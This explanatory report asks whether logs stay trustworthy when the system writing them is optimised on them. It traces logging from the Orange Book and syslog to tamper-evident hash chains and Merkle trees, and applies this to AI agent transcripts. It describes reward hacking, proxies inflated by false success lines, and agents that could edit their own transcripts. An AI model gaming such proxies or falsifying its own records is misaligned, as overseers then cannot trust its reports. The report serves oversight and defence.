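# Can logs be trusted when the system that writes them is optimised against them?

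## What a log is and who writes it

A log is a stored sequence of entries, each recording one event in a computer system, such as a user signing in, a disk filling up or a payment failing. Engineers read logs when a program breaks, and auditors read them when somebody disputes what the program did. In most software, the program that a log describes also writes it, because programmers put the logging commands in its code. For decades this seemed a small worry, because although an ordinary program might be faulty, nothing in the way people made it favoured false entries over true ones.

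AI systems have put that assumption in doubt. Developers train them by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them towards whatever scored well, and the score often depends in part on what a system writes about its own work. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, writes a long record of its own work, which is often the main evidence of what it did.

### A backup job and its one line

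Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in the draft *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define an event as any observable occurrence in a computing asset. For example, a program might copy a company's database to a storage service elsewhere every night at one o'clock. Each copy is an event. The program then records it by adding a log entry to a file, which is a line with the date, the time and the words "backup complete".

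If somebody counts the lines at the end of the month, the count is a metric. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction to a common set of tools for making software observable, describes metrics as numeric data aggregated over a period of time. A trace follows a single piece of work through its stages. A trace of the backup would hold one timed record for reading the database, another for compressing it and another for uploading it. Telemetry is the general word for all the data a running system sends out about itself, and the primer notes that the application's own code has to emit it. The line, the count and the trace are therefore all self-reports, meaning statements a system produces about its own behaviour.

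Now suppose the company judges the job by whether its line appears in the log. A screen in the office shows how many of the last hundred nights have the line, and someone gets a phone call when the number drops.

A reader of that file can ask four questions about it, and answering one does not answer the others. The first is whether the entry is true. The line for the 14th doesn't prove that a usable copy from that night exists. To find out, someone has to fetch the copy from the storage service and restore it. The second is whether anyone has changed the entry since it was written. The file may have said "backup failed" at twenty past one and been edited to show a better result by nine. A hash chain, a log in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, makes such later edits detectable.

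If a nightly backup job has logged only 29 lines in 30 nights, anyone can see that an entry is missing, because the job runs on a schedule. Failed logins follow no schedule, so a log that is missing one looks the same as the log of a quieter day. It also matters who wrote the entry. In this example, the backup job wrote it. The storage service may keep its own list of the files it received, which would be an independent record that the backup job cannot control.

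American rules on federal records, as reproduced by FindLaw, require agencies to have controls for reliability, meaning that records represent the facts fully and accurately, and for integrity, meaning that records are complete and unaltered. Engineers usually use "integrity" to mean only that nothing has been changed, and treat completeness as a separate property. The narrower use is safer because an unaltered file can still be missing entries.

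### Faults, intruders and writers with something to gain

Most bad records come from unintentional faults. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes one in a backup job. An engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, meant to clear a standby database and wiped the live one. Colleagues looked for the nightly backup and found the storage bucket empty. The backup procedure had been using version 9.2 of a copying tool on a version 9.6 database, and the mismatch made the tool stop with an error. The system emailed failure notices, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they weren't properly authenticated, and nobody noticed they were missing. GitLab recovered from a snapshot that an engineer had taken about six hours earlier for another purpose, but still lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts.

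The backup job failed and its failure notice was correct, but it got lost. Faults like this aren't biased toward hiding failures. A crash can lose the record of a good copy as easily as the alarm about a bad one, so ordinary testing catches many of them. GitLab now runs a daily test that restores its database backups, which checks the copies directly without relying on the job's report.

Someone who breaks into the company's network poses a different problem, because they may want to delete the log entries that record the break-in. The program wrote those entries correctly, so defenders try to protect them from later tampering. They send copies to another machine or chain the entries together with cryptographic hashes. Neither measure can show whether the entries were correct when they were written.

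Copies and hash chains don't stop a writer that gains from a false entry from recording one. If a backup job writes "backup complete" after the upload failed, every copy of the log will contain the false line, and the hash chain will still verify.

A system can come to write false entries like this without anyone planning to deceive. Suppose the company has many branch offices, each with its own version of the backup job, and uploads fail on five nights in a hundred. Version A fetches the copy back and checks it before writing its success line, so it logs 95 lines per hundred nights. Version B writes the line as soon as the upload begins, perhaps because its programmer found that simpler, so it logs 100. Head office compares the counts and installs version B everywhere, and staff can no longer use the line to tell when an upload has failed.

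*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) applies the same logic to research laboratories. For selection to occur, methods must vary, they must affect success, and successful ones must spread. These conditions hold where universities hire people by their number of publications. The laboratories in the paper's computer model never cheat, but they tend to copy weaker methods that yield more publishable results, so the rate of false discoveries rises. Having laboratories repeat one another's experiments slowed the decline in the quality of methods in the model but did not stop it.

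For evidence from actual science, Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. Average power for small effects was 0.24, with no sign of improvement between 1960 and 2011 despite repeated appeals from statisticians. They grant that the data are not conclusive, but their model shows that selection would be enough to produce this pattern, whatever else was going on. *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, a later paper on the same process, reduces the requirements to a bottleneck in hiring and promotion and a link between getting through it and numbers that people can exploit. Head office creates the same kind of bottleneck when it chooses a backup script.

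### Optimisation pressure and reward hacking

Optimisation pressure is any process, whether training, reward or selection, that favours a system for how its reports look. Training can apply much more of it than head office does, because head office only picks between two finished scripts, while training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model towards whatever raised the score.

Reward hacking is researchers' term for a system getting a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes it as exploiting flaws, ambiguities or shortcuts in the reward function. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that researchers often treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

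The backup job is simple enough to put in numbers. Write J for true performance, here the share of nights with a usable copy, and Ĵ for the proxy that head office looks at, the share of nights with a line. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the gap between them as

g = Ĵ − J.

The gap is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 for version A and 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05 for version B. A third version, C, skips the upload whenever the network is busy but still writes its log line. Its Ĵ remains 1.00, but its J falls to 0.80, so the gap grows to 0.20.

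The same paper gives a working sign of over-optimisation, which is that the proxy rises while true performance falls. The move from A to C fits that description, but the move from A to B does not, because J stays the same. The paper allows that reward hacking can also take this second form. *Detecting Proxy Gaming* credits Skalse and colleagues with the first formal definition of reward hacking, under which a proxy is "unhackable" if raising it can never lower true performance. Version C shows that a count of lines fails that test.

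Head office cannot tell B from C, because both show 100 lines. If C finishes sooner, it may well be the one that spreads. Calculating the gap requires a value for J, which has to come from a source other than the job's own line.

### The parts of an AI agent and their records

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, a program that gives the model its task, carries out the commands it writes and feeds back the results until the work ends. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text is called the chain of thought. The transcript is the stored record of the whole run, including messages, reasoning, tool calls and outputs.

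A grader is a program, a model or sometimes a person that scores a run in training or testing. A monitor is a person, program or model that reads records of a system's behaviour to find misconduct. Once developers use a monitor's verdicts in training, it is also a grader, and training favours records that get good verdicts.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may finish by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The "backup complete" message has the same problem. To score the work rather than the agent's report of it, a grader has to check the database.

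Even a careful test may rely on a log. In one of Anthropic's illustrations, a coding agent has to fix a flaw in a login system, and one of the checks looks for a "blocked" entry in the security log. The software being repaired presumably writes that entry itself. The illustration also includes tests that try to log in with an empty password, so the result would not depend on that entry alone.

Nearly everything in a transcript passes through the harness, though the harness composes only a little of it.

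| Record | Source of the content | Component that files it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model | The harness, if the model's provider passes the text on |
| Message to the user, such as "all tests pass" | The model | The harness |
| Tool call | The model | The harness |
| Tool output | The tool | The harness |
| Errors, retries and times | The harness | The harness |
| Files or database after the run | The programs that changed them | None; anyone with access can inspect them |

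Training acts mainly on the model, so it affects the model's own words first. The harness is mostly ordinary software with ordinary faults, but these can be serious. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found one in SWE-agent, a widely used harness. When the model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection in its record. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, yet each appeared complete. The team found 33 such records among the 365 unaltered ones they checked, nearly all from SWE-agent.

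The same team audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Language models did the audit by reading source code. Verdicts from a second vendor's model matched on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave partial credit to the other, but the sample that human annotators re-judged did not include this property.

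Dai and colleagues also tested a hash chain. They added one to the log of a harness called aider, then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model never produced in 14 others. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. It would have exposed the same changes if someone had made them after the log was written.

An agent that writes software usually has tools for editing files and may be able to use them to change its own transcript, which makes it harder to tell who wrote the transcript. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposal for signed records of agent runs, therefore places the log store and the signing key where the agent's tools cannot reach them. Readers must then trust the component that collects the log. According to the proposal, a valid signature still does not establish that every recorded event is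 true or that every session was reported.

### What a report is worth under pressure

This report is about when a self-report still carries information after training or selection has optimised the reporter on it. A report carries information when it is more likely in one state of the world than in another. Someone who knows that uploads fail on five nights in a hundred is 95 per cent confident of a usable copy before opening the log. Under version A, a line in the log raises that confidence to 100 per cent, assuming the check never errs. Under version B, confidence stays at 95 per cent because the line appears whether or not the upload worked.

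A system can also fall between the two. Suppose version D writes its line on all 95 good nights and on two of the five bad ones. A line from D then means a usable copy in 95 cases out of 97, or about 98 per cent. Where a real system falls depends on how heavily its score rests on the report and how heavily a false report is penalised. Formal models of a biased reporter are attempts to make this relationship exact. How far a reader can trust the log also depends on whether the line is there. On three nights in a hundred version D writes nothing, and each time the copy really is missing, because head office's way of choosing never favoured a job for leaving the line out.

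## How programs came to describe themselves, from the 1970s to the 2020s

The first computer security specialists did not rely on a program's account of itself, because its author might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, traced the problem to shared computers. Older machines served one user at a time, so staff could run secret work separately and guard it. On a shared machine, programs from users with different security clearances were in memory together, and only the operating system kept them apart. Anderson's panel found that virtually no system of the day could withstand a user who deliberately attacked that separation.

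The panel built its plan around the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a running program to reach a file, a device or another program. It compares each attempt, including the kind of access, with a list of what the program's user may do, so a program with permission only to read a file cannot change it. Anderson credited the idea to Lampson and to Graham and Denning, and set three conditions for any working version. It must be tamperproof, it must check every access (including those the operating system makes), and it must be small enough to test thoroughly.

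Such a monitor is a natural place to keep a log. If the nightly backup job has to go through it to open the database, the monitor can record the attempt even if the job's programmer wrote no logging command. The entry would show that the job opened the database at one o'clock, but not whether the copy was any good, because the monitor checks permissions and has no information about what the job is for.

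### Audit trails and the Orange Book

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) describes audit trails that grew out of the records computer centres kept to bill people for machine time. The report considers how well these trails could expose misuse. Someone using a stolen password would probably show up, because their activity would add to the real owner's and might come at odd hours or in unusual volume. The trails probably would not expose an authorised user who copied two records too many.

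The hardest case was the user the report calls clandestine, who could take control of the whole machine and work below the level at which it recorded its audit trail. This user could even temporarily alter the operating system so that it recorded nothing. An investigator who had only the audit trail would then have to look for missing entries.

James P. Anderson Co. thought each major component should ideally have a separate trail, preferably kept by its own small computer. The idea came from networks, where an intruder who wanted to leave no record would have to subvert every machine along the route. The company acknowledged that separate trails also make more work for the people who compile and read them. Most large systems didn't record failed logins because doing so would take too much capacity. A log of failed logins could also be dangerous if it held passwords that people had mistyped.

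In December 1985, the US Department of Defense turned some of this thinking into a standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly known as the Orange Book after its cover.

The Orange Book graded systems from D, the lowest, to A1. "Trusted computing base" was its name for the parts of a system that security depends on. From class C2 upwards, that base had to create the audit trail and protect it from alteration or destruction. It had to be able to record logins, file openings and deletions, program starts and administrators' actions. Each entry gave the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* adds that auditors should be able to trace everything a particular user did, or everyone who opened a particular file.

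An ordinary application therefore could not control how this trail described it. The trail could still be incomplete, because the standard let administrators choose which events to record, to save money and make analysis easier. A C2 system also didn't have to come with evidence that its makers had implemented a reference monitor, a requirement that began with division B.

### Syslog and its messages

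In the 1980s Eric Allman wrote syslog as part of Sendmail, a program for delivering email. It let Sendmail send its log messages to a separate process, which could save them to a file, show them on an operator's screen or forward them to another machine. Other programs adopted it, and syslog became the usual way to log on Unix systems long before it had a written specification.

Lonvick (2001), in *The BSD syslog Protocol*, eventually documented how existing versions behaved. Lonvick observed that programmers had always had "total control" over what would trigger a message, and they chose the wording too. One example is from su, a Unix command for switching to another account. It records a failed attempt by a user called lonvick to become root, the administrator. The message is a single line of text with five parts.

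| Part | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | `<34>` | Category 4 (security) times 8, plus severity 2 (critical) |
| Time | `Oct 11 22:14:15` | The sending machine's local time, with no year or time zone |
| Host | `mymachine` | The sending machine's name for itself |
| Tag | `su` | The program that produced the message |
| Content | `'su root' failed for lonvick on /dev/pts/8` | Free text, including the terminal that lonvick was using |

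Nothing in the format guarantees that this line corresponds to an actual login attempt. If a fault made su send it when nobody had tried to log in, or send nothing after a real attempt, syslog would still have worked correctly.

The receiving machine doesn't have to check the time or the host name, so a badly configured computer can report under another's name. An attacker can also send a false notice that a stopped service is running again, which administrators may accept without checking. Lonvick compares the danger to the bolas spider, which lures male moths by imitating the scent of a female and then eats them.

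Real messages can also disappear. The original protocol sends each one without requesting acknowledgement, so if the network drops it, neither end detects the loss. *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009), the later standard, explains why guaranteed delivery isn't always desirable. A sender that has to wait for the collector must stop whenever the collector stops, and on Unix systems the syslog process has such high priority that this can halt the whole machine. The standard describes a compromise in which the sender deliberately discards messages and notifies the collector. It recommends discarding less severe messages first, so a program's own severity ratings affect which of its messages are kept.

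In the 2009 format, the su message now has a year, a time to the millisecond and a full network address for the machine. Senders can also add sequence numbers and state how accurate their clocks are. If messages 41 and 43 arrive, a reader can tell that 42 is missing. But an event the program never reported gets no number, so it leaves no gap.

Gerhards acknowledges that the syslog protocol cannot detect old messages that have been recorded and resent, and suggests cryptographic signatures as a defence. Hash chains, from the same branch of research, detect changes to stored entries. Neither contributed to syslog's popularity. Lonvick attributes much of that to simplicity, since a program could start sending messages before anyone had set up a machine to receive them.

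### Byzantine faults

Sequence numbers and guaranteed delivery deal with lost messages and with crash faults, in which a component behaves correctly until it halts and then sends nothing. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named a worse kind of fault in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). A component with a Byzantine fault may keep running and send anything, including different messages to different recipients.

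In the Byzantine generals problem, several generals surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some may be traitors. Suppose a commander has two lieutenants. The first receives the order "attack" from the commander, then hears from the second that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander gave conflicting orders or the second lieutenant misreported the order, and the first cannot tell which.

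Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that with ordinary messages the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two thirds of all the generals are loyal. To tolerate m traitors there must be at least

n = 3m + 1

generals, which means four for one traitor and seven for two. If the generals can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge, they can cope with any number of traitors.

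This method guarantees that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order, and that it is the commander's order if the commander is loyal. If the commander is a traitor, the method guarantees only that the loyal lieutenants agree with one another. A program that writes its own log is in the commander's position, so reliable servers can agree on its message even when it is false.

Everyday logging handled only crash faults because Byzantine methods need extra machines and rounds of messages, and they still can't correct a false report from the only component that observed the event. For most log entries, that component is the program itself, and its owners had little reason to suspect that its entries were fabricated.

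### Intruders and Stoll's printers

They did have reason to suspect intruders. Syslog stores messages in files on the machine where it runs, and Lonvick notes that their protection depends on the integrity of that machine. An intruder with administrator privileges can change those files like any others, and keeping copies on another computer doesn't ensure that the compromised machine's later messages are accurate.

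Clifford Stoll found a way around this in 1986 at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. Stoll, an astronomer working as a computer manager, was looking into a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts for computer time when he discovered that somebody was using the laboratory's machines without permission. The intruder had gained an administrator's powers, so the machines' own logs could no longer be trusted. Stoll attached printers and separate computers to the lines the intruder used to connect. These recorded what the intruder typed and what came back, and nobody logged in to the laboratory's machines could edit or even detect the record.

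*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988) describes how Stoll watched an intruder for most of a year and found that the connection led to Hannover in West Germany. The intrusion first showed up in a billing record, the same raw material from which the audit trails of 1980 had developed.

The printers captured only what crossed the wire. If a command started a program inside the machine, the printout showed only the command and any reply, so Stoll had to read a great deal of paper and work out the rest. Such an independent record is hard to falsify, but it tends to contain less explanation than a program can give of its own work.

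### Observability and traces

By the 2000s, a single web search at a large internet company could pass through many programs on many machines, and when it was slow, engineers couldn't easily find out which one was causing the delay. They came to describe what they wanted as observability, a term Rudolf Kalman had introduced in control theory around 1960. In his sense, a system is observable if someone who records its outputs for a limited time can work out its internal state.

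For a simple class of systems, Kalman's definition leads to an exact test. Write x for the state, a list of n numbers, and y for the outputs. Suppose the state changes according to ẋ = Ax and the instruments show y = Cx, where A and C are fixed tables of numbers (matrices). The system is observable exactly when the matrix made by stacking

C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹

has rank n, which means that its rows contain n independent pieces of information about the state.

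The state of a trolley rolling along a track at constant speed is its position and speed, so n = 2. An instrument that measures position has C = (1 0), and CA is then (0 1). The rank is 2, and two position readings are enough to calculate the speed. An instrument that measures only speed has C = (0 1), which makes CA zero and the rank 1, so recording the speed for any length of time won't show where the trolley is.

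The matrix C describes an instrument that the trolley cannot influence. In software, the program's own code takes the place of C. Its programmers decide which parts of the state to output and what to call them, and an update can change the program's behaviour and its outputs at the same time. Engineers kept Kalman's term, observability, but used it more loosely to mean how well they can explain a system from the data it emits.

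*Dapper* (2010), by Benjamin Sigelman and colleagues, describes a widely copied tool that Google built to follow a request from program to program. Dapper gives each request an identifier, which the programs pass along with it. Each piece of work done for the request produces a span, a record with a name, a start time, an end time and the identifier of the span that caused it. The spans form a tree, called the trace of that request.

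Google's engineers put the recording code into a few libraries that nearly all the company's programs already used, so most programmers didn't have to do anything. To limit the overhead, the first production version kept only a sample of about one trace in 1,024. That was enough to find slow spots in a busy service, where the same thing happens thousands of times an hour, but it would usually miss an event that happened only once.

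OpenTelemetry, formed in 2019 when two earlier projects merged, brought this approach to software in general. One night's trace of the backup job might look like this.

| Span | Caused by | Start | End | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | – | 01:00 | 01:20 | OK |
| Copy database | Backup | 01:00 | 01:08 | OK |
| Upload | Backup | 01:08 | 01:20 | OK |

An engineer who wants a faster backup can see that the upload takes twelve of the twenty minutes. If the program omits the upload span, the engineer can't tell whether those twelve minutes were an upload, a wait for the network or some step for which nobody wrote a span. If the job skips the upload, the backup span ends at 01:08 with no gap, and only a reader who expected an upload would notice that anything was missing.

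A wrong label can be harder to spot. Suppose the program starts the upload span when it puts the file in a queue, and closes it with the status "OK" when a worker takes the file out. If the worker then fails to send the file, the trace still has three spans and the times still add up, but the upload never happened. A wrong parent identifier moves the span into another night's trace, so the engineer investigates the wrong run.

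Dapper offers some protection where one program calls another, because both can record their side of the call. A server can't receive a request before the client sends it, so if the logs show it arriving earlier, a clock is wrong. This check works only if the second program keeps its own record, as the storage service might, and many steps inside a program have no second record.

Engineers accept these limits because self-instrumentation is very detailed and takes little effort. A program can record that it is on its third attempt to upload customer 4071's files, while an outside observer might see only some network traffic. A programmer can add that detail in a minute or two. In debugging, the person who wrote the logging command is often the one who reads the result, so a misleading entry wastes only their own time. A separate system of records would seldom be worth the trouble for that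 purpose.

### Telemetry from coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, now use these tools. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built OpenTelemetry into the harnesses of their agents, Claude Code and Codex. Whoever sets up the agent configures this telemetry through a file or environment variables, and chooses which machine receives the records. The person who controls those settings can therefore decide whether any records are made.

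*Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026) tested several August versions of Claude Code on Windows, comparing the harness's telemetry with network traffic and with the operating system's list of programs that had started. In a plain trial, the agent ran one command that wrote a short text to a file. The harness logged the tool's name, the command, an identifier that also appeared in the model's request, a mark for success and a duration of 373 milliseconds. All three records agreed, and the file was on the disk.

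The entry gave the size of the command's output in bytes but not the output itself, which is available only through traces, a feature that was still in beta and that Holmwood didn't test. Separate switches controlled whether the setup collected user prompts and the details and content of tool use. Holmwood turned them all on, so a company that has turned on fewer would presumably collect less.

The telemetry also left out things that the harness did on its own. Claude Code wrapped the model's command in a longer script before passing it to the operating system. The script also saved the name of the current folder to a temporary file, and none of this appeared in the log entry. In one run, the operating system recorded 26 programs that the harness had started by itself and that neither the telemetry nor the network traffic accounted for. They included version-control commands and a search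 for other editors running on the machine.

Holmwood grants that it may be wrong to equate such housekeeping with genuine tool calls. It looks more like work that nobody thought to log than work that was concealed. The finding also covers only one product on one operating system. But anyone using the telemetry to list everything the agent's software did on that computer would have missed all 26.

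The operating system's record was more complete but much harder to use. A session with a single tool call produced around 900 process events, none of which carried the call's identifier. To find the call's events, Holmwood had to put a recognisable marker in the command beforehand, whereas the entry in the harness's own log was already labelled.

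## Logs protected by cryptography, 1991 to 2013

Stoll's printers worked because the intruder could not reach the paper. Few owners could attach a printer to every line, so cryptographers looked for a way to keep a log on an ordinary disk and still detect any later change to it. Their first solution came from work on how to date documents.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addresses how an inventor could prove when an idea was first written down. On paper, the inventor could use a laboratory notebook with numbered pages sewn into the binding and have a notary stamp it regularly. A digital file has no bound pages, and someone can edit it without leaving any mark on the disk.

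A service could keep a dated copy of every document, but it would need a lot of storage, it could read its clients' secrets, and it could help a client by lying about a date. Haber and Stornetta solved the first two problems by having the client send only a hash of the document. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the "fingerprint" in a hash chain. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, so the hash identifies the document without revealing it. The service adds the time and signs the result.

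To stop the service from lying, the scheme links its certificates. Certificate 57 contains the hash from request 56, along with a hash of the data linking certificate 56 to earlier ones. The service then tells client 57 who made request 58. Suppose that in June the service wants to issue a certificate dated March. Clients already hold the March certificates, each of which fixes the contents of the one before, so the service cannot insert another. Nor can it issue a certificate dated next March, because that would have to include requests nobody has made yet. Anyone who doubts certificate 57 can ask client 58 for the next one, then client 59, and so on.

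The only remaining way to cheat was to fabricate a chain of certificates long enough to wear out the most suspicious challenger. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested printing a summary hash in newspaper advertisements every day. Libraries would keep the newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), which includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with the latest hash circled in the *New York Times*.

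Hash functions can weaken as computers get faster and mathematicians find flaws. Bayer and his co-authors therefore recommended stamping a document again, together with its old certificate, before the old method fails. They acknowledged that the 1991 paper's proposal to renew the certificate alone was a mistake.

### Hash chains and forward integrity

The same linking works inside a single log. Write mᵢ for the i-th entry, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of text end to end. The chain is

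hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ),

starting from an agreed value h₀, such as a row of zeros. Suppose the nightly backup job keeps a chained log for thirty nights and entry 14 reads "backup failed". The hash h₁₄ depends on that entry, h₁₅ depends on h₁₄, and so on up to h₃₀. If someone changes entry 14 to "backup complete" and leaves the rest alone, the hashes no longer match.

But H is public, so an intruder who controls the machine can change entry 14 and recompute the seventeen hashes from h₁₄ to h₃₀ in far less than a second. The altered log will then pass every check. A reader can detect the edit from the chain only if they got h₃₀, or another hash from the 14th night onwards, from somewhere the intruder could not reach.

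A program can use a secret key to tag each log entry with a message authentication code, which nobody without the key can produce. But the program needs the key to tag new entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine can get the key and forge tags.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee's answer, in 1997, was to keep changing the key. They wanted forward integrity, meaning that someone who breaks in today cannot forge the entries from before the break-in. Bellare and Yee (2001) later set out the theory more fully and applied it to access logs. In its simplest form, the program tags entry i with the key Kᵢ, computes

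Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ),

and erases Kᵢ. Hashing forwards is easy and reversing a hash is infeasible. An intruder who arrives after entry 20 finds K₂₁ and can compute every later key, but can't recover K₁₄ to put a valid tag on a false entry 14. The owner keeps K₁ on a safe machine and can compute all the keys from it.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) combined the changing key with a hash chain. Each tag covers the current hash of the chain, and therefore every entry so far. The entries were also encrypted so that an intruder could not read the old ones. An earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps in detail and suggests uses such as electronic wallets, which connect to a bank's computer only occasionally. The wallet commits its first key to the bank, so a thief cannot later delete the log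 and claim it never existed. When the log ends, the wallet writes a closing entry and erases the last key.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged the scheme's limits. An intruder who controls the machine also controls what it logs from then on. Even the entry being written at the moment of the break-in is at risk if the program has not yet erased its key. Cryptography can reveal that a file was deleted, but preventing deletion takes hardware that nobody can overwrite, for which they suggested write-once disks or paper printouts. A footnote in the conference paper mentions Stoll's printer. They added that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one does not need the scheme, because it can send each entry there as it writes it.

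### A log cut short

An intruder is likely to care most about the last few entries before the takeover, because they may show how it happened. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), Ma and Tsudik argued that Bellare and Yee's scheme and Schneier and Kelsey's scheme both left these entries open to deletion.

Suppose entries 18 to 20 record a break-in. The intruder deletes them and leaves entries 1 to 17, all with genuine tags. Schneier and Kelsey had expected the trusted machine to detect the loss at its next contact. Ma and Tsudik replied that this required knowing how many entries there should be, and most logs record events at irregular intervals. K₁₈ is gone, so nobody on the machine can write a valid new entry 18, and the log has to stop at entry 17. A nightly backup log with no new entries would look odd within a day, but a log of failed logins might plausibly go weeks without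 one.

Their own design replaces the separate tags with one running tag. The program updates this tag with each new entry and erases the previous value, so the intruder finds only a tag that covers all twenty entries and can't work back to the one that covered only the first seventeen. But a reader who wants to check one entry has to check the whole log, unless the program also keeps a tag for each entry, and that needs extra protection.

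A simpler remedy is to store the number of entries and the latest hash somewhere else. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a chained log in software that screens AI-written plans for editing genomes. The authors point out that every prefix of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a log with its last entries deleted looks the same as one that never had them. Their checking program can compare the log with a count and hash stored elsewhere, but whoever installs the software has to provide that store.

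Such a checkpoint protects only the entries before it. If the owner saves one after entry 15, an intruder can still remove entries 16 to 20, so the more often the owner saves checkpoints, the fewer entries an intruder can remove.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

Checking an old entry against a checkpoint can take a long time. If a newspaper prints the latest hash of a chain with a million entries, checking entry 3 requires recomputing nearly a million hashes. Bayer and his co-authors shortened the check with a tree of hashes, which Ralph Merkle had used earlier for a directory of public encryption keys.

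Hashing each entry in an eight-entry log gives t₁ to t₈. Hashing neighbouring pairs of these gives t₁₂ = H(t₁ ‖ t₂), t₃₄ = H(t₃ ‖ t₄), t₅₆ and t₇₈. Hashing those in pairs gives t₁₂₃₄ = H(t₁₂ ‖ t₃₄) and t₅₆₇₈, and hashing these two together gives the root, r. The newspaper prints only r. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, its owner supplies the entry and three hashes.

| Hash supplied | What the reader computes |
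|---|---|
| None | t₃ = H(m₃) |
| t₄ | t₃₄ = H(t₃ ‖ t₄) |
| t₁₂ | t₁₂₃₄ = H(t₁₂ ‖ t₃₄) |
| t₅₆₇₈ | r = H(t₁₂₃₄ ‖ t₅₆₇₈) |

If the result matches the printed root, entry 3 was in the log when the newspaper went to press. To pass off a different entry 3, a forger would need other hashes that still led to r, which would require finding two different inputs with the same hash. The reader does not need to see the other seven entries, which may be confidential.

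Each hash in the proof takes the reader up one level of the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. A proof for a tree with N entries therefore needs about log₂ N hashes. Eight entries need 3 hashes, because 2³ = 8, and about a million entries need 20, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. With a modern hash of 32 bytes, the 20-hash proof takes up 640 bytes.

Bayer's group didn't expect trees to replace chains, because a chain fixes the exact order of entries more directly. They imagined a company chaining its own accounts and sending the final hash for each period to an outside service, which would combine it with other companies' hashes in a tree. Many later systems work this way.

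A growing log also needs a second kind of proof, which shows that today's version still contains yesterday's. Crosby and Wallach's history trees of 2009 provided both kinds, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) explains in *NovaFabric*, a paper on sealed records of AI agents' work. In the example above, t₁₂₃₄ was the root when the log had four entries. A reader who saved that root needs only t₅₆₇₈ to compute the root for all eight entries and confirm that the first four have not changed. Other sizes can take a few more hashes, but the proof grows only with the logarithm of the log's length.

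### Certificate Transparency and two versions of a log

Websites made this a practical problem. A browser trusts a site because a company called a certificate authority has signed a certificate linking the site's name to its encryption key. If an authority makes a mistake or an intruder gets into its systems, a stranger can obtain a certificate for somebody else's site and impersonate the site without the owner ever finding out.

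In 2013 Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google published a specification for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for these certificates. Each log's operator keeps the certificates in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root along with the number of entries. Browsers can require evidence that a certificate has gone into a log, and site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

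The log accepts fraudulent certificates as well as legitimate ones. It exposes fraud by making each certificate visible to the site's owner, who knows whether anyone requested it.

This fails if the operator keeps two versions of the log, one that shows the fraudulent certificate to the victim's browser and another that omits it for the site's owner. Both trees are valid, and neither reader can detect the fork alone. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, the specification described the danger and called for readers to exchange the signed roots they had received, but left the method for later work. Ewa Syta and colleagues supplied a method in which independent witnesses sign each new root and readers reject any root without their signatures.

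Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after a proof that the new tree extends the old. Two conflicting versions would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If readers required only three signatures, one corrupt witness could be enough to get both versions accepted, because the other four could split evenly between them.

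Haber and Stornetta had considered witnesses in 1991, in a scheme without any central service. The hash of a document selects k other clients at random to date and sign it. If a fraction ε of the clients are dishonest, a forger has to try about

(1/ε)ᵏ

documents before one selects only accomplices. With half the clients dishonest and twenty signatures, that is about a million attempts.

A witness can also show that someone has cut a log short, because it has kept a root that covers more entries than the log now contains. It has no information about entries added after the last root it signed, and it cannot check whether any entry is true.

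### A test on 10,000 events

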